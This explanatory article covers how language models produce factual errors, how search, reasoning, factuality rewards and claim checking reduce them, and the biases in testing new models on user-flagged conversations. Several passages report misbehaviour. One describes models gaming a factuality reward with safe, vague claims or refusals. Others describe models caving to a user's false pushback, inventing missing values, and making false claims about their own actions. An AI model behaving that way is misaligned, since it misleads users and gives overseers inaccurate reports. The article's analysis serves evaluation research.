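Search cut the average failure rate by half for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The gains were largest in research and medicine. But GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law with search than without it, and so did Claude Opus 4.5 on coding.

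Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking had the lowest average failure rate, 53.8%, down from 64.8% for the older GPT-5-thinking.

These rates are much higher than the 1% or so that OpenAI reported on LongFact, but the two benchmarks measure different things. HalluHard's questions are harder, and the model has to cite a source for each factual claim. A true statement fails if the model cites the wrong source for it.

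The grader also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked whether the sources supported more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The grader agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Even if every disagreement between the grader and the students were a good claim that the grader rejected, these mistakes would explain only about 12 percentage points of the failure rate. Claude Opus 4.5 with search would still fail on about 17% of its research claims.

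Fan, Delsad and colleagues argue that checking the same number of claims from each answer keeps the comparison between short and long answers fair. This stops long answers from dominating the average, but a model would still score better by making only safe, general claims.

### What still goes wrong with search on

On the research questions, search greatly reduced citations of sources that do not exist or that the model describes wrongly. It was less effective at reducing claims that the cited source does not support.

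| Model | Faulty source, without → with search | Unsupported claim, without → with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

The difference between the two models may come from their sources. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, while Claude more often cited encyclopedias. A research paper is normally the better source, but many are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model may then describe a paper's details after retrieving only its title and a short excerpt. Users will find this kind of error hard to spot because the link leads to a real and relevant paper.

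HalluHard checks whether a source supports a claim, so a claim copied accurately from an unreliable page passes.

Models also misread pages that they can open. *Calling the AI bluff*, a September 2026 test by Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace for AI services, used pairs of web pages that differ by one row. One page gives the requested value, such as the current price, and the other does not. Both contain a decoy, such as an old price. When the value was missing, 16 models invented one in 70.7% of cases. Telling them to leave missing values blank and not to guess lowered the rate to 20.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 of 36 cases to 6, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 14 to 1.

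This is a small test with one run per model, but the effect is large and adding the instruction takes almost no effort. The figures don't measure how often the instruction also made models leave out values that were on the page, so a model that left every field blank would get a perfect score.

A mistake in the question can misdirect a search. DeepLearning.AI's article *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test of six models with search tools, run daily from February 9 to 22, 2026, using questions about BBC news reports in six languages. The models had trouble with questions that contained a mistake, such as a wrong name. They were also more likely to be wrong when the page they found lacked the necessary fact.

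Finally, the model may not search at all. GPT-5.5 Instant decides when to search, so it has to detect when its memory may be wrong. This is probably hardest for things that appear only a few times in its training data. Fan, Delsad and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models tended to decline the questions about invented items but guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an invented title is absent from the training data, while an obscure one appears there enough to prompt a guess.

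If the same familiarity influences whether a model searches, the model will skip some of the searches it most needs. A developer could make it search every time, but users would then wait longer even for answers it would have got right without searching.

### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers can retrieve related facts, compare them and detect contradictions. Reasoning helps most when the model has the necessary information but would otherwise combine it wrongly.

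Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models on seven medical tasks, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Reasoning significantly reduced errors in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to missing knowledge.

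Reasoning helped much less in *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on artificial worlds whose facts the testers control. In the 12 hardest settings of one of its tests, reasoning lowered the average error rate from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one of those settings, it raised the rate for Opus from 42.0% to 46.1%.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned about HalluHard's legal questions. All of these results are without search.

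| Model | Reasoning effort | Failure rate | Claims checked | Different sources cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

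For GPT-5.2, most of the improvement came from turning reasoning on at all. Low effort did better than medium effort, but the claims came from only 100 conversations, so a difference of a few points could be chance. At high effort and without search, the model had a lower error rate on law (25.7%) than GPT-5.2-thinking with search at its default setting (35.6%).

Raising Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort hardly changed its failure rate, but its answers contained more claims, so the number of failed claims in the sample rose from about 547 at low effort to 651 at high effort. The real increase may be larger, because the grader checked at most five claims per answer. Users would also have waited longer for the high-effort answers.

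Reasoning can also add mistakes. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that a wrong step early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to further errors that the model never corrects. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) instead attributes the factual errors of two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to training that mainly rewarded success in mathematics and programming and did little to encourage factual accuracy. HalluHard's results fit this explanation, since DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning versions had almost the same average failure rate, 76.8% and 75.8%.

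### Rewarding factual answers in training

A developer can instead reward factual accuracy directly. The model writes several long answers to the same question, a checker scores each one claim by claim, and reinforcement learning favors the highest-scoring answers. The quality of the reward depends on the checker.

It also depends on what the reward measures. Suppose a user asks why a lighthouse no longer has a keeper, and a good answer would cover five key points. The table compares three possible answers.

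| Answer | True claims | Share true | Key points covered | Average of the two shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three safe sentences | 3 of 3 | 100% | 1 of 5 | 60% |
| Forty general facts about lighthouses | 40 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 5 | 50% |
| A full explanation with two mistakes | 18 of 20 | 90% | 5 of 5 | 95% |

If the reward is the share of claims that are true, a full explanation gets the lowest score, and the model learns to write less. A refusal may score highest if the reward treats an answer without claims as free of errors. Adding a bonus for each true claim discourages very short answers, but a list of general facts then gets the highest score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that a model could get high scores for accuracy and detail with answers that are useless to the person who asked.

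Its solution is to reward accuracy, detail and relevance together. According to *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), the relevance part of the reward compares each answer with a reference answer. *From Refuse to Richness* replaces the general measures of detail and relevance with a list of key points for each question, as in the last two columns of the table.

Key points can also discourage vagueness. If a key point requires the year in which the lighthouse became automatic, "in the 20th century" gets no credit. The drawback is that a person or another model has to write a good list for every training question. An answer also gets no credit for being useful in ways the list doesn't cover.

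*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a training method meant to achieve both high precision and high recall. Full recall would mean including every correct fact that belongs in the answer. Nobody has a complete list of those facts, so the method uses a checklist based on what the original model can already state correctly, and a separate model that estimates whether each claim is true. The training rewards the model for including facts on the checklist and does not penalize it for omitting facts it never learned.

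This method also avoids live web searches during training. At SAFE's average of 94 searches per answer, scoring eight answers to each of 10,000 questions would take about 7.5 million searches. A checker that works offline is much cheaper, but it may score some false claims as true, and the chat model could then learn to make more of them.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* found that rewarding the model for correct reasoning, as well as for a correct final answer, did not significantly improve long answers.

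### Leaving out or marking doubtful claims

A model can apply the confidence-threshold rule to each claim in a long answer and drop or qualify only the doubtful ones, but this requires a good estimate of how likely each claim is to be true.

One common way to estimate whether a claim is true is to ask the model to write several answers to the same request. A claim is more likely to be true if it appears in all of them than if it appears in only one. But a model can make the same mistake every time. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a biography in which a model gets the person's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. The model's other biographies of the same person are similar, so the false claims look reliable. When asked only about the profession in a new session, the model gives inconsistent answers.

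Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, uses such questions to find doubtful claims:

1. The model writes five long answers to the same request and splits them into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes up to three short questions and answers them in a new session, without seeing the long answer.
3. It estimates how far these short answers contradict the claim or anything before it in the long answer.
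4. The method combines this with the share of the five long answers that support the claim.

A contradiction also lowers confidence in later claims, because they may depend on the earlier mistake. If F(j) is the degree to which the short answers agree with claim j, the weight of the contradictions at claim i is

W(i) = Σ (1 − F(j)) × e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over all claims j from 1 to i

The constant λ determines how quickly the effect fades. If λ is 0.5 and only the first claim meets a contradiction, with F = 0, the weight is 1 for that claim, 0.61 for the second and 0.37 for the third. (The published formula then multiplies W by the share of long answers that support the claim and calls the result "uncertainty". This would give a claim without any support the lowest uncertainty, so the formula is probably missing a step.)

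Fan, Duan and Xu tested the method on 50 people from FActScore and 50 topics from LongFact, using six models. They measured its success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | FActScore | LongFact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity (based on word probabilities) | 0.620 | 0.552 |
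| Share of long answers that support the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

The short questions improved only slightly on the simpler method. IUQ did worst on biographies with GPT-4o, scoring 0.748. GPT-4o's short answers contradicted its long ones less often than the other models' did, so its remaining errors may be ones it makes consistently, which this kind of check cannot find. All six models are older than the current leading ones, and the method might work less well on newer models for the same reason.

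To see what these scores mean for a user, suppose the confidence scores of true and false claims follow two bell curves of the same width. Removing the claims with the lowest confidence scores would then also remove some true claims, as shown below.

| Goal | True claims lost at an AUROC of 0.740 | True claims lost at an AUROC of 0.864 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove half of the false claims | 18% | 6% |
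| Remove 90% of the false claims | 64% | 39% |

Small reductions in errors therefore remove fairly little useful content, but making answers nearly error-free would remove much of it. The developer could instead keep the doubtful claims and mark them as uncertain, but users might learn to ignore the warnings because most would be on true claims. If 5 of 100 claims are false and the AUROC is 0.740, a system that marks half of the false claims would also mark about 17 true ones, so about seven out of eight warnings would be unnecessary.

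Developers can also choose the cutoff using answers that people have already checked. A 2024 method by Mohri and Hashimoto, which Fan, Duan and Xu compare with IUQ, does this with a statistical technique called conformal prediction. For each checked answer, the developer finds the lowest cutoff that would remove all of its false claims. A cutoff that does this for about 90% of the checked answers should also do it for about 90% of new ones, if the new questions are of the same kind. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but then the cutoff has to be very high and little of the answer may remain.

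IUQ also takes a lot of computation. Each GPT-4o biography contained about 20 claims, which led to 44 short questions and 133 short answers. The method used about 47% more tokens than a competing one that also compares several long answers. That much computation might be acceptable for a medical report, but it would be hard to justify for every message in a chat.

### Checking a draft before sending it

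IUQ relies on the model's own knowledge. A system can also check a draft against outside sources, much as the graders in the previous section do, and correct or remove the claims that fail. This can catch errors that the model makes consistently. It can also find citations that don't support the claims they are attached to, if the checker opens the full source.

Checking ten answers with HalluHard's grader, about 120 claims in total, cost $0.11 in search fees. The language model that read the evidence cost more, but the total was about a third of the cost of using an OpenAI model with its own web search. Delay is likely to be a bigger problem for a chat product, since each claim may need up to five rounds of searching. A developer could shorten the wait by checking several claims at once, or by checking only the riskier ones, such as doses, dates and legal citations.

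An overly strict checker also removes good information. In the tests of ElementCheck described earlier, GPT-5.1 caught 80% of unsupported sentences but rejected 33% of supported ones. Suppose a checker with those rates reviewed 100 claims, 5 of them false, and deleted everything it rejected. The error rate would fall from 5% to about 1.5%, but the answer would lose about 31 of its 95 true claims along with 4 false ones. Searching again for the rejected claims before deleting them would be better, but it takes more time.

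Rewriting a claim to match the evidence keeps more of the answer than deleting it. But the new wording can also be wrong, so the system has to check it.

Developers should also avoid using the same checker to correct drafts and to measure the result. Suppose a checker always catches the same 4 of 5 false claims and never rejects a true one. After those 4 are removed, it will find no errors in the final answer, even though one remains. The same problem arises if a developer uses a checker as the reward in training and then reports that checker's verdicts as evidence of improvement.

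### Errors that build up over a conversation

All of these remedies become harder to apply in a long conversation. Before each reply, a chat model receives the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. If it has named the wrong person as the builder of a lighthouse and the user asks for more, it may describe that person's other buildings, and each new statement makes the original mistake look better established.

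HalluHard provides some evidence of this. In the fields that required citations, failure rates rose in later answers. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect sources in the first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Most did not, so repeated sources probably explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have asked for more obscure details, which would raise the failure rate even without any earlier mistakes.

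In coding conversations, the failure rate fell in later answers. Fan, Delsad and colleagues explain that these conversations usually begin with a broad request to build something and then turn to narrower problems, such as fixing one function. Narrow problems give the model fewer chances to invent a library or a command. Conversation length alone therefore doesn't predict whether errors will increase.

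Users can also introduce errors. If someone asks why Thomas Reed built the lighthouse in 1875, when he built it in 1871, the model may cite events from the wrong year to explain the decision. Searching for the wrong date may make the answer worse by turning up pages about something else. The model needs to check the question's assumptions before it answers.

Pushback can also cause errors. Suppose the model gives the correct year and the user replies, "No, it was 1875." The model now has two dates in its input, and training on human ratings may have taught it to agree with the user. If it accepts the new date, it may also change other correct claims to fit, such as the builder's age at the time. But a model that never changed its answer would be no better, because users are often right when they object.

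A new search gives the model evidence that does not depend on what it or the user said earlier. The system could also repeat the disputed question in a new session, as IUQ does, so that the conversation does not influence the answer. A user can do the same by opening a new chat and asking only about the disputed fact, without suggesting an answer.

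## Testing a model on conversations that users flagged

Developers can test a new chat model on conversations in which users reported a factual error. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of its earlier models reported such errors, removes identifying details, and has the new model answer them. This is the only test under the heading "Hallucinations" in the GPT-6 Astra system card of September 2026.

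OpenAI checks whether each new answer contains any factual error, and whether it repeats the specific error that the user reported. Suppose a user reported that ChatGPT had named the wrong builder of a lighthouse. A new answer with the right builder but the wrong opening date contains an error but does not repeat the reported one. An answer with the same wrong builder counts on both measures. Subtracting the share of answers that repeat the reported error from the share that contain any error gives the share that avoid the reported error but make another.

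OpenAI intends these conversations to be especially prone to errors. It expects the error rates on them to be "much higher than the true error rates in production" and warns against treating those figures as the rates that ChatGPT users experience.

The card leaves out several details that affect what the test measures, including whether users pressed a button or complained in a message, which models wrote the original answers, how many conversations the set contains, and how much of each conversation the new model sees. In a separate coding test in the same card, OpenAI keeps the earlier conversation fixed and has the new model write only the final turn. If it tests the flagged conversations the same way, the new model's input may include mistakes from an older model's replies. If the input also includes the user's complaint, the test partly measures whether the model accepts a correction.

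Some original answers may also be impossible to recreate, because GPT-5.5 Instant can draw on a user's past chats, files and email, which a de-identified copy of one conversation may lack.

The test was different a month earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update of ChatGPT's models, used three sets of prompts:

- **Factuality-heavy prompts**, which represent real ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts.
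- **Flagged conversations**, in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors.
- **High-stakes prompts**, which are difficult questions about medicine, law and finance.

A grading model with web access looked for errors, and OpenAI reported both the claim-level and the response-level error rates. The Astra card omits the claim-level rate and the other two sets, so readers can't tell from it whether Astra improved more or less on flagged conversations than on other prompts.

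### Results by release

OpenAI has published results on flagged conversations for a series of models since March 2026, starting with *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which reported results with and without web search. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* gave separate figures for claims and whole answers. The table shows relative reductions in errors, labeled "claims" or "answers" where OpenAI gave both.

| Model | Compared with | Flagged conversations | High-stakes prompts |
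| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, with web search | Earlier models | 22.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, without web search | Earlier models | 9.6% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | 33% (claims), 18% (answers) | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 23% (claims), 3% (answers) | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August version) | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 30% | Over 60% |
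| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% | About 60% |

(For GPT-5.5, the table assumes that "23% more likely to be correct" means 23% fewer false claims.)

In four of the five comparisons that include both sets (all but GPT-5.6 Sol's), the gain was smaller on flagged conversations than on high-stakes prompts. But flagged conversations may not be unusually hard to improve on. In August, both new models improved about as much on flagged conversations as on factuality-heavy prompts, and GPT-5.6 Luna's gain was larger only on high-stakes prompts. One possible reason is that medical and legal questions often have an authoritative guideline or statute that a model can learn or look up.

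The results for GPT-5.3 Instant suggest that better use of search reduced errors more than better recall did. On flagged conversations, the reduction was more than twice as large with web search as without it. OpenAI writes that the model has become better at combining what it finds online with its own knowledge.

The two figures for GPT-5.4 also give a rough idea of the share of answers with errors. Suppose GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 made the same number of claims per answer, and errors were spread at random among the claims. A 33% reduction in false claims would then produce an 18% reduction in flawed answers only if roughly 80% of GPT-5.2's answers and 65% of GPT-5.4's contained an error. The estimate would change if GPT-5.4 gave longer answers or if errors were clustered. For comparison, OpenAI found major errors in 11.6% of gpt-5-main's answers to ordinary ChatGPT prompts.

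The reductions reported for successive releases can be multiplied together only if the prompts, grader and measure were the same each time. If they were, errors on flagged conversations would have fallen by about 75% from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant to the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the safety part of the Astra card, OpenAI cautions that its datasets and graders change, and that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable.

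OpenAI's written findings for the GPT-6 models are qualitative. According to the system card, Astra made far fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated the reported errors less often. OpenAI found a similar pattern for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later in September. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) extends the test to GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, and its *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises "a significant step up on factuality and coding".

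The gains for Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were largest at very low reasoning settings. According to OpenAI, the lowest settings account for the vast majority of ChatGPT usage, so ordinary users should benefit. But a single percentage can mislead, because a reduction measured at low effort may be much larger than the one a user gets at high effort.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a more precise figure for Astra, from what appears to be a different test. On an "internal hallucination benchmark", Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. OpenAI does not say that this benchmark uses the flagged conversations, and such low rates would be surprising on prompts chosen for their difficulty. The scores in the announcement are each model's best at any reasoning effort. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, the Stanford researchers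 Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the benchmark, not even the number of test items.

Small sets of conversations give noisy results. If a model errs on 30% of 200 randomly chosen conversations, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. With 2,000 conversations, it is about 2.

### Why a better model may gain little

Flagged conversations contain a larger share of difficult prompts than ordinary use does. Suppose a model gets 5% of the easier half of prompts wrong and 35% of the difficult half, for an overall error rate of 20%. The difficult half produces seven of every eight errors, so if users flag a random sample of errors, seven of every eight flagged conversations will contain a difficult prompt.

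Suppose a new model never errs on the easy prompts but is no better on the difficult ones. In ordinary use, the error rate falls from 20% to 17.5%, a relative reduction of 12.5%. On the flagged conversations, the reduction is only 2%, because easy prompts make up so little of the set.

OpenAI does not publish a breakdown of the flagged conversations by type of question. Given the sources of error described earlier, many of these conversations probably involve rare facts.

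Flagged conversations probably also include errors about recent events. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant includes an example question about the biggest signing of baseball's 2025–26 offseason. GPT-5.2 Instant names Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, from the previous offseason. GPT-5.3 Instant names Kyle Tucker's contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers.

The same question is ambiguous, because "biggest" could refer to the total value of a contract, the salary per year or the effect on the sport. A user who had one meaning in mind might report an answer that was correct under another. When the new model is tested on the question, it may choose either meaning, and its score depends on which one the grader accepts.

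Long conversations are also difficult, because the model has to find the relevant details among many messages and avoid building on its earlier mistakes.

A model that corrects the reported error can also make new ones elsewhere in its answer. In the baseball example, GPT-5.3 Instant goes on to state the contract's length and value, compare the salary with those of other players, and describe Tucker's record since 2021, any of which it could get wrong.

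Suppose an old model repeats the reported error 60% of the time when it answers again, and each of the 19 other claims in its answer has an independent 5% chance of being false. The new model never repeats the error but is otherwise the same.

| Measure | Old model | New model | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that repeat the reported error | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Claims that are false | 7.8% | 4.8% | 39% |
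| Answers that contain any error | 85% | 62% | 27% |

The improvement is 100%, 39% or 27%, depending on the measure. The response-level rate falls least because an answer counts as a success only if every claim is right.

The share of responses with at least one error can also fall because answers become shorter. If 5% of claims are wrong, for example, cutting answers from 20 claims to 11 would lower that share from 64% to 43%.

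Shorter answers could explain part of the gain for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, OpenAI found that their answers were about 45% and 35% shorter, respectively, than those of their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,764, so length is a less likely explanation for its gain. Answers to the flagged conversations may differ in length from those on HealthBench, and the claim-level rate would have helped to show how much length matters.

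### How an equally good model can appear 69% better

OpenAI's selection of conversations can also make progress look faster than it is. The conversations were chosen because users flagged errors in the old model's answers, so if the users were right, the error rate of those answers is 100%. Any model that sometimes answers these prompts correctly will appear to be an improvement, even the old model if it is run again.

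In the example with 5% and 35% chances of error, the flagged prompts are seven-eighths difficult and one-eighth easy. An equally good model would err on

7/8 × 35% + 1/8 × 5% = 31%

of them. Compared with the recorded failures, that is a 69% reduction, even though the new model is no better than the old one.

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. The old model failed on these prompts partly because they were difficult and partly by chance, and the bad luck does not carry over to a new attempt. If q is the chance of error on a prompt, an equally good model's expected error rate on the recorded failures is the average of q² divided by the average of q, both taken across all prompts. The apparent improvement is smaller when the model fails more consistently on the same prompts. In each row below, the overall error rate is 20%.

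| Chance of error | Error rate on a new attempt at the failed prompts | Apparent improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% on every prompt | 20% | 80% |
| 5% on half, 35% on half | 31% | 69% |
| 0% on half, 40% on half | 40% | 60% |
| 0% on four-fifths, 100% on one-fifth | 100% | 0% |

The illusion disappears only in the last row, where the model always fails on the same prompts.

Someone who saves ChatGPT's worst answers and tries the same questions on each new version can easily make this mistake. Most of the answers will probably improve, but the old version would often have improved on some of them too if asked again.

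The remedy is to run the old model again on the same prompts and compare its new answers with the new model's. In the example, the old model would also err on 31% of the prompts, so the apparent improvement would disappear. OpenAI compares the error rates of its old and new models on these conversations, which suggests that it reruns the old model. If it used the recorded failures as the baseline, the old model's response-level error rate would be about 100%.

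The baseline must come from attempts that played no part in choosing the prompts. Suppose a developer runs the old model a second time to confirm each failure and keeps only the prompts on which it fails again. About 98% of the remaining prompts are difficult, and an equally good new model would err on 34% of the remaining prompts. Because the old model failed on all of them, the new model would still appear to make 66% fewer errors. The developer needs to run the old model a third time on these prompts to get a fair baseline.

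### What bias remains after rerunning the old model

Running the old model again removes the effect of luck, but the prompts still reflect the old model's weaknesses. A new model may have different weaknesses, so it can do better on these prompts while doing equally badly on others.

Suppose each model has a 35% chance of error on half of all prompts and a 5% chance on the other half, though the halves may differ between the models. The table shows the new model's results on prompts that the old model failed. If the old model tries those prompts again, its error rate is 31%, however much the halves overlap.

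| Share of the old model's difficult prompts that are also difficult for the new one | New model's error rate | Apparent improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 31% | 0% |
| 80% | 27% | 14% |
| 50% (no more than chance) | 20% | 36% |

Successive models from the same company probably share most of their weak spots, because they learn from much of the same text. A bias of 36% is therefore unlikely, but a bias of 14% would be large compared with some of the gains OpenAI has reported.

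OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in another part of the Astra card. To test whether its models resist "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around their safety training, it used attacks built to defeat earlier GPT models. In one category of biological risk, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of these attacks and Astra resisted 97.3%. OpenAI writes that the earlier models' low scores are expected because of how it made the prompts, and that they do not represent performance on real traffic. Testing on flagged conversations puts the model that produced the failures at a similar disadvantage, though probably a much smaller one.

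The direction of the bias depends on where the conversations came from. If they came from users of the model that the new one is being compared with, the new model has an advantage. If they came from users of much older models, they weren't selected for either model's failures, so the bias should be smaller. It would still favor whichever of the two has less in common with those older models, which is usually the newer one.

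A developer can measure this bias by collecting flagged conversations from users of both models over the same period and testing each model on both sets. If each model does better on the other's failures by the same margin, the two have different weaknesses but similar accuracy. If the new model is more accurate, it should score higher when the results from both sets are averaged. This comparison requires failures from users of the new model, so a company can include it in a launch announcement only if it tested the model with users beforehand.

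The repetition rate is also biased because a new model can replace one false statement with another. Suppose the old model always names Smith as the builder of the lighthouse, the new one always names Jones, and the actual builder was Reed. The repetition rate falls from 100% to zero, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

For facts that a model can only guess, even the old model may rarely repeat the reported error. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. If a user had reported the first, neither later answer would have counted as a repetition. The measure is more useful for widespread misconceptions, where models tend to give the same false answer. A fall in the repetition rate is good evidence of greater accuracy only if the response-level rate falls too.

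### Which errors users notice

A conversation enters the set only if a user thinks, rightly or wrongly, that it contains an error and reports it. Users most easily notice errors on subjects they know, such as their own job or town, and errors with visible consequences, such as code that fails because it calls a nonexistent function. A wrong date in a biography has no visible consequence, and a user who asked for the date probably didn't know the right one.

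OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant includes an example of an error that a user might miss. The user uploads a worked algebra problem and asks whether it looks right. GPT-5.3 Instant first calls the work correct, then finds that the solution fails, and finally wrongly concludes that the equation has no real solution. GPT-5.5 Instant finds the mistake in the user's algebra and then a real solution. A student who had made that mistake might well accept the older model's conclusion and never report it.

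Even people whose task is to look for errors miss some of them, as OpenAI found when it checked its GPT-5 grader against human reviewers. An ordinary user is not looking for errors and may read only part of a long answer. Some users in the study of programming assistants did not comment on a model's false claims about its own actions. (They may have noticed and not cared, so silence is weak evidence that an answer was right or that the user believed it.)

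Users notice some kinds of error more often than others, which can reverse the result of a comparison between two models. Suppose an old model makes 1,000 obvious errors and 1,000 subtle ones, each in a separate conversation. Users report 20% of the obvious errors and 1% of the subtle ones, so the test set contains 200 conversations with obvious errors and 10 with subtle ones. A new model makes half as many obvious errors but twice as many subtle ones, so it makes 25% more errors in ordinary use. On the flagged conversations, it makes 43% fewer errors than the old model, assuming the old model is equally likely to repeat both kinds when it tries again.

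Grading the whole answer reduces this problem somewhat, because a grader with web access can find errors that the user missed, but only in conversations that someone flagged. A model may write thousands of plausible but false answers about obscure historical figures, and few will enter the set if readers have no reason to doubt them.

The people who report errors may also differ from other users. An expert might report a small technical mistake that a beginner would miss, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day has more chances to report errors than an occasional user. A set with many reports from a few frequent users would overrepresent their interests. A developer could limit the number of conversations from each user and compare the subjects of the flagged conversations with those of a random sample.

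### When the user is wrong

Some complaints will be about statements that are true. The user may have outdated information, have misread the answer, or object to an opinion or the answer's tone. Even the trained annotators in the FActScore study, who all used the same source, sometimes disagreed about whether it supported a claim.

Mistaken reports can make up a large share of the total even if users rarely make them, because most answers are accurate. Suppose 10% of answers contain an error, and users report 2% of the flawed answers and 0.2% of the accurate ones. Out of 100,000 answers, users would report 200 of the 10,000 flawed ones and 180 of the 90,000 accurate ones. Mistaken reports would then be 180 of the 380, or 47%, even though users are ten times as likely to report a flawed answer as an accurate one.

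The share of reports that are mistaken rises as the model improves. If only 5% of answers contain an error and users behave as before, there are 100 valid reports and 190 mistaken ones, so 66% are mistaken. These rates are invented, and the real ones could be very different. But a developer who relies on user reports will need to check them more carefully as errors become rarer.

A mistaken complaint has little effect on the response-level rate, because the grader looks for errors in the new answer and does not have to rely on the user's opinion. It does make the set easier by adding a prompt that the old model answered correctly. It can distort the repetition rate more. If a user reports the correct date of 1871 as an error, a new model that gives the same date appears to repeat the mistake. If 20% of reports were mistaken, a model that always answered correctly would have a repetition rate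 of about 20%.

A developer could make the model less accurate by training it to avoid the statements that users reported. The model might learn to replace 1871 with the date the user preferred.

The Astra card does not mention a step to confirm the reported errors. OpenAI may well have one, since its grader could check each reported statement before the test begins. Publishing the share of complaints that were valid would help readers interpret the repetition rate and see how much a company can learn from user reports.

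When a question is ambiguous, neither the user nor the model may be clearly wrong. Removing these conversations would make the grading more reliable, but would also exclude cases where the model should have asked what the user meant or stated its assumption. A developer could instead keep them as a separate group and score them differently.

### How the set ages

The correct answer to some questions changes over time. If a user asked in 2025 who held a certain office, someone else may hold it when the developer runs the test a year later. A grader that searches the current web may then judge the original answer by the facts at the time of the test, not those at the time of the conversation. Giving the model and the grader the date of the conversation helps, but their searches may still return pages written after that date.

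Newer models also have an advantage on questions about events that were recent when the user asked. A question about baseball's 2025–26 offseason was difficult for a model whose training data ended before the offseason began. A later model may have learned the answer in training without being any better at questions about events after its own cutoff.

Suppose a fifth of the conversations are about events after the old model's training cutoff. The old model makes errors in 60% of these and 30% of the rest, or 36% overall. The new model's training data covers those events, so it makes errors in 30% of all the conversations, which is a 17% reduction. But its own users will ask about events after its own cutoff, and it may make errors in 60% of those conversations. The effect should be smaller with web search on, because both models can then look up what happened.

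Replacing old conversations with new ones keeps the questions current, but it restores a new model's advantage over its immediate predecessor. Suppose a company builds a new set for each release from the failures of the previous model, and successive models share 80% of their difficult prompts, as in the earlier example. Each model would appear 14% better than the last, even if they were all equally good. After five releases, someone who multiplied the results would conclude that errors had fallen by 54%.

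An old set is therefore fairer in one way but less realistic, so a developer can keep part of the set fixed to track changes over time, add a new part for each release, and report the results separately. If the new model improves much more on the old questions than on the new ones, its more recent training data may be the reason.

### Reuse in training

Flagged conversations are useful for training as well as testing, because they are some of the best available evidence of where a model has misled real people and what needs fixing. But if a developer uses the same conversations for both, the model may do well on the test because it has learned the answers to those particular questions.

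Removing exact copies of test conversations from the training data isn't enough to keep the two sets separate. Thousands of people may ask about the same baseball signing, so a training example from one user can contain the answer to another user's test question. Splitting the conversations by subject or date would reduce this overlap more than splitting them at random.

OpenAI takes such precautions in other tests. For half of the jailbreak prompts in the Astra card, it used an attacking model that had not produced any training data. After Astra's training was complete, OpenAI also built some of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions. It doesn't say whether it took similar precautions with the flagged conversations, so readers cannot tell whether the model had trained on them or on similar ones.

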